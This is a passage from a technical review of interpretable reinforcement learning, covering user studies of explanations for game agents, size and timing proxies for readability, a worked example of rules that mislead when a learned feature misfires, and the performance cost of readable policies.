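Qian and colleagues did include people. They gave 50 participants a decision tree for MsPacman and four game states, asked which action the tree would choose, and then asked how much they trusted it. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. This is one path through it:

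1. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97, so go left.
3. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so go left and choose action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path, but it doesn't mention a ghost, a wall or a pellet, and nobody could use it to predict what the agent will do by looking at the game. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the path, and its explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. The researchers acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning.

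The study is weak evidence even about whether people can follow a tree. The printed tree starts with feature 13, but the four questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000, so the questions seem to belong to a different tree. The printed tree is also a shortened version of the one that played the game. The answers appear only in charts, and there was no comparison group without a tree. This evidence does not adequately support the paper's conclusion that its policies preserve "human comprehensibility and trust".

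Other studies tested explanations that aren't rules. *RACCER* (2023) used counterfactuals, which are examples of how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. People who saw its examples correctly predicted 76% of the agent's actions, compared with 71% for people who saw examples from an earlier method. The difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't show how well people would have done without any explanation.

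*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of the policies of agent teams in two small studies, with 20 and 21 participants. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with the baseline. In the first study, the researchers told participants how many answers they had got right before asking them to rate the explanations, so the ratings may partly measure how pleased participants were with their scores.

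### When explanations help with a decision

Explanations can help when they contain something close to the answer. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, people had to work out which rewards an agent prioritized in a driving game and Pac-Man. Showing them the agent's expected reward of each type helped in both games. Adding selected clips of the agent's play gave no further improvement.

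*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations help people debug an agent. The agent had to collect ingredients and use devices to complete a recipe, and participants had to identify what in its surroundings had led it to do something unexpected or undesirable. In this randomised trial, 37 people saw explanations and 33 saw none. The trial assessed their accuracy separately from their satisfaction, trust in the agent and mental effort, so its design is a good one to copy for testing rules. A general list of rules might be less useful for this task than an explanation of one particular action, so it would need its own trial.

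Working alongside an agent is a harder test. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced gamers played together with an agent. Those given text or audio explanations scored 114 on average, compared with 125 for those given none. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.136), but the explanation groups had only 24 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. These groups also improved somewhat faster from session to session, though not significantly (p = 0.087). One of the two formats weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent.

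An explanation can be true and clear without changing anyone's decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating in advance how much a person could gain from an explanation's information if they used it perfectly. It applied this to two older studies of people working with AI on text, neither of which involved agents. Explanations had helped people detect deceptive text but had done little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations for the second task contained hardly anything that people couldn't already work out.

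R1, "if `enemy_near`, jump", could fail in the same way. Someone who has watched the agent jump over ten enemies already knows the rule. R1 would be more useful to someone who must decide whether the agent can work in a room with a low ceiling. The paper recommends first testing people without any explanation, to find out what they're missing.

### Feeling that you understand

Many studies only ask people whether an explanation was clear. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with how often people correctly identified an agent's goal. They trained Ms. Pacman agents with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to choose the agent's goal from the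 four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct goals | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clip of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| A forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| A description of its next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
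| An image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

People found the description of the next action almost as clear as the clips, but those who read it got only about half as many goals right. Their very confident answers were slightly less accurate than guessing, though there were only 48 of them. People gave the reward forecast the lowest rating for understanding, but their answers with it were the second most accurate.

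Even the forecast's second place comes mostly from one goal. The agent that tries to lose a life is the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. They identified it 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three goals. With the action description, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but 36% of all their answers were "survive", so a preference for that answer explains some of their success.

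These results fit the distinction between an agent's policy and its goal. A step to the left could take Ms. Pacman towards a dot or away from a ghost, so knowing the next action isn't enough to identify the goal. The clips show several actions in a row. A complete set of rules might also help people identify the goal, but Towers and colleagues didn't test one. They also report that some participants found the survey confusing and that it had no attention checks after the opening questions. These problems could have lowered accuracy, but they don't explain why participants felt they understood.

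A study of rules should collect people's predictions as well as their ratings, and should ask for the ratings before telling people their scores. An explanation that leaves people confident and wrong may do more harm than no explanation.

### Replacing people with a stopwatch

Human studies are slow and expensive, which makes it hard to compare thousands of policies. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used two measurements of a program instead:

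- **The time it takes to choose one action.** This stands for the work of following a single decision by hand.
- **Its size in bytes.** This stands for the work of reading the whole policy.

They first rewrote every policy in plain Python, with each calculation written out separately and no fast library functions. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got almost the same scores.

One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, which calculates a score for each of three actions. The score for pushing left is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575. At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.03, pushing left scores −0.83, doing nothing scores 0.15 and pushing right scores 0.68, so the car pushes right. Calculating these scores takes six multiplications. The rule hidden in BASIL's policy, to push in the direction the car is moving, gives the same answer with one comparison.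 The rule would take less time to apply, and most people would probably find it easier.

Kohler and colleagues distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four kinds: linear policies, decision trees, small neural networks, and oblique trees, whose tests compare a weighted sum of several readings with a threshold. The tasks were classic control problems, simulated robots, and four Atari games with object positions given as input.

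No kind of policy was best everywhere. Trees were easier than neural networks when measured by time, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. But a neural network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. A small neural network best balanced return and simplicity in LunarLander, while a tree did so in Pong. The number of readings in the state was the most important predictor of how simple a task's good policies were.

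The paper argues that its measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. But those studies mostly asked people about models that classify data, and nobody read the 40,000 policies. Agreement on a broad point, such as trees being easier to understand than equations, doesn't show that the measurements can predict which of two trees a person would find clearer.

The measurements also don't reflect meaning. Replacing `enemy_near` with `F7` leaves the running time about the same and makes the program eight bytes smaller each time the name appears, so the less readable program gets the better score. The measurements exclude work done before the program starts, such as finding the enemy on the screen. Kohler and colleagues also mention a problem with loops, because a loop that runs longer in some states has no fixed size when all its steps are written out.

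### An exact rule that still misleads

Suppose the key-and-door agent chooses every action using only R1, R2 and R3, in that order. The rules then match the agent in every state, including new ones. However, a neural network computes `enemy_near` from the image. All the enemies in training were red, and the network learned to output true for anything red close to the agent.

Now put the agent in new levels with blue enemies as well as red ones, and with red flowers on the ground. Out of 100 states, 30 have an enemy nearby, and 20 of those enemies are blue. Of the other 70 states, 14 have a red flower nearby. (For simplicity, assume that no state has both.)

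The agent jumps in 24 states, 10 because of a red enemy and 14 because of a flower. A person who looks at the screen and applies R1 expects it to jump in the 30 states with an enemy. They are right in the 10 states with a red enemy and the 56 states with neither an enemy nor a flower, or 66 out of 100. A person who gets a printout of which facts are true instead of the picture is right in all 100.

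The rules pass the first two tests, and whether they pass the third depends on what people see when they take it. They would do badly on the fourth, because someone who reads R1 and approves the agent for the new levels will see it walk into 20 of the 30 enemies. That person needs a record of how often `enemy_near` is true when an enemy is near, measured in levels like the ones where the agent will work. Making the rules shorter or raising their fidelity wouldn't help.

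Readers of the MsPacman tree can at least see that the name "feature 13" doesn't explain what the feature represents. If someone renamed it `ghost_near` without checking that it tracks nearby ghosts, readers might trust the tree more but overestimate how well they understood it.

*Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) introduces HyperCombinator, an agent with a small set of linear formulas. At every step, a neural network selects one formula, and that formula alone calculates the action from readings such as speeds and joint angles. A person can see exactly which formula the agent used and how much each reading contributed.

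Suppose a simple agent of this type has two formulas for its speed:

- Formula A: speed = 0.5 × distance to the door + 0 × distance to the enemy
- Formula B: speed = −0.5 × distance to the door + 0 × distance to the enemy

The network picks formula A when the enemy is far away and formula B when it is close. With the door 4 metres away, the agent moves towards it or away from it at a speed of 2, depending on the formula. Both formulas are exact and give the enemy a weight of 0, but the enemy's distance determines which way the agent goes. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge this limit, describing their agent as interpretable once you know which formula it has chosen, because nothing explains the choice.

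### Does readability cost performance?

HyperCombinator gives a fairly clean measurement of what simpler formulas cost. Wabartha and Pineau trained it with SAC, a standard method for controlling robots, and compared it with SAC's usual neural policy on a set of simulated control tasks:

| Policy | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with its usual neural policy | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 |
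| HyperCombinator, up to 64 formulas | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 |
| HyperCombinator, up to 8 formulas | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 |

The average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With eight formulas, the agent was at most 3% worse than SAC in 57% of the tasks. The gap was larger in mazes, where a four-legged robot has to find its way as well as walk. The 64-formula version could solve all four mazes but needed more training than the neural policy, and the eight-formula version mostly solved only the simplest one.

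The experiment measures what is lost by using only a few formulas, not everything that would be lost by making the whole policy readable, because the choice between formulas stays as complicated as before. The network that makes this choice has three layers of 1,024 units each, which means over two million weights. Eight formulas are also less readable than they sound, since they contain 816 numbers for a robot with 17 readings and six motors.

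Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues have argued that people shouldn't assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When the data have meaningful features, many different models often perform about equally well, so there's a decent chance that at least one of them is simple. Rudin also argues that an explanation extracted from an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the model. For important decisions, she advises looking for a good readable model first.

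Several results support her view. The rules for KeyDoor earned more reward than the network they came from, and in Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that only policies above a certain level of simplicity could solve the game. But much of her evidence comes from single predictions, such as whether someone will be arrested again, while an agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row. A simple model that is wrong in a few critical states can crash the lander.

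A readable policy may be long or perform poorly because its facts were badly chosen or because the search was too limited. The rules for the corridor lamp shrank from 512 to one when the agent got a better fact. None of the policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled could solve Seaquest, but they tried trees of only a few fixed sizes and copied each one from a neural network, so their result doesn't rule out a readable policy that could. Anyone choosing between a readable policy and a network should measure the difference on the task in question, with the best facts available.

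### How large the tasks have been

By late 2026, readable policies had worked in tasks that were large in one respect, but rarely in tasks that were large in several. The Mario rules by Coppens and colleagues could use any of 2,400 inputs. Kohler and colleagues report fairly simple policies that solve Pong, which has 20 readings, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17. They found none that solve Seaquest, which has 180 readings and 18 actions. BlendRL and NEXUS have done much better in Seaquest than purely rule-based agents, but they use neural networks to control movement.

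The trees by Qian and colleagues have the strongest results with images. They almost exactly matched the returns of two networks in MsPacman, and got 99% and 103% of the networks' returns in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions. However, the trees' inputs are unnamed features, so these results are evidence that a tree can replace the last part of a network, but not that a person can read the tree. The phone network in Terra and colleagues' tests is the closest to an industrial system, but it is simulated and each antenna has only three actions.

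Language-model agents act by writing text or computer code. None of the experiments described here extracted a lasting set of rules from such an agent and checked them against its behaviour, although unpublished or less visible attempts may exist. The closest is RBRL, where a language model writes new rules for every decision, but those rules don't describe how the model itself works.

Qian and colleagues mention language models only as future work. They suggest treating the user's prompt as the state and each piece of text the model produces as an action. A language model typically chooses from tens of thousands of pieces of text at every step, compared with 18 actions in RoadRunner. Someone would also have to decide which facts about a conversation the rules may mention, and check that each fact is true when its name suggests it should be.
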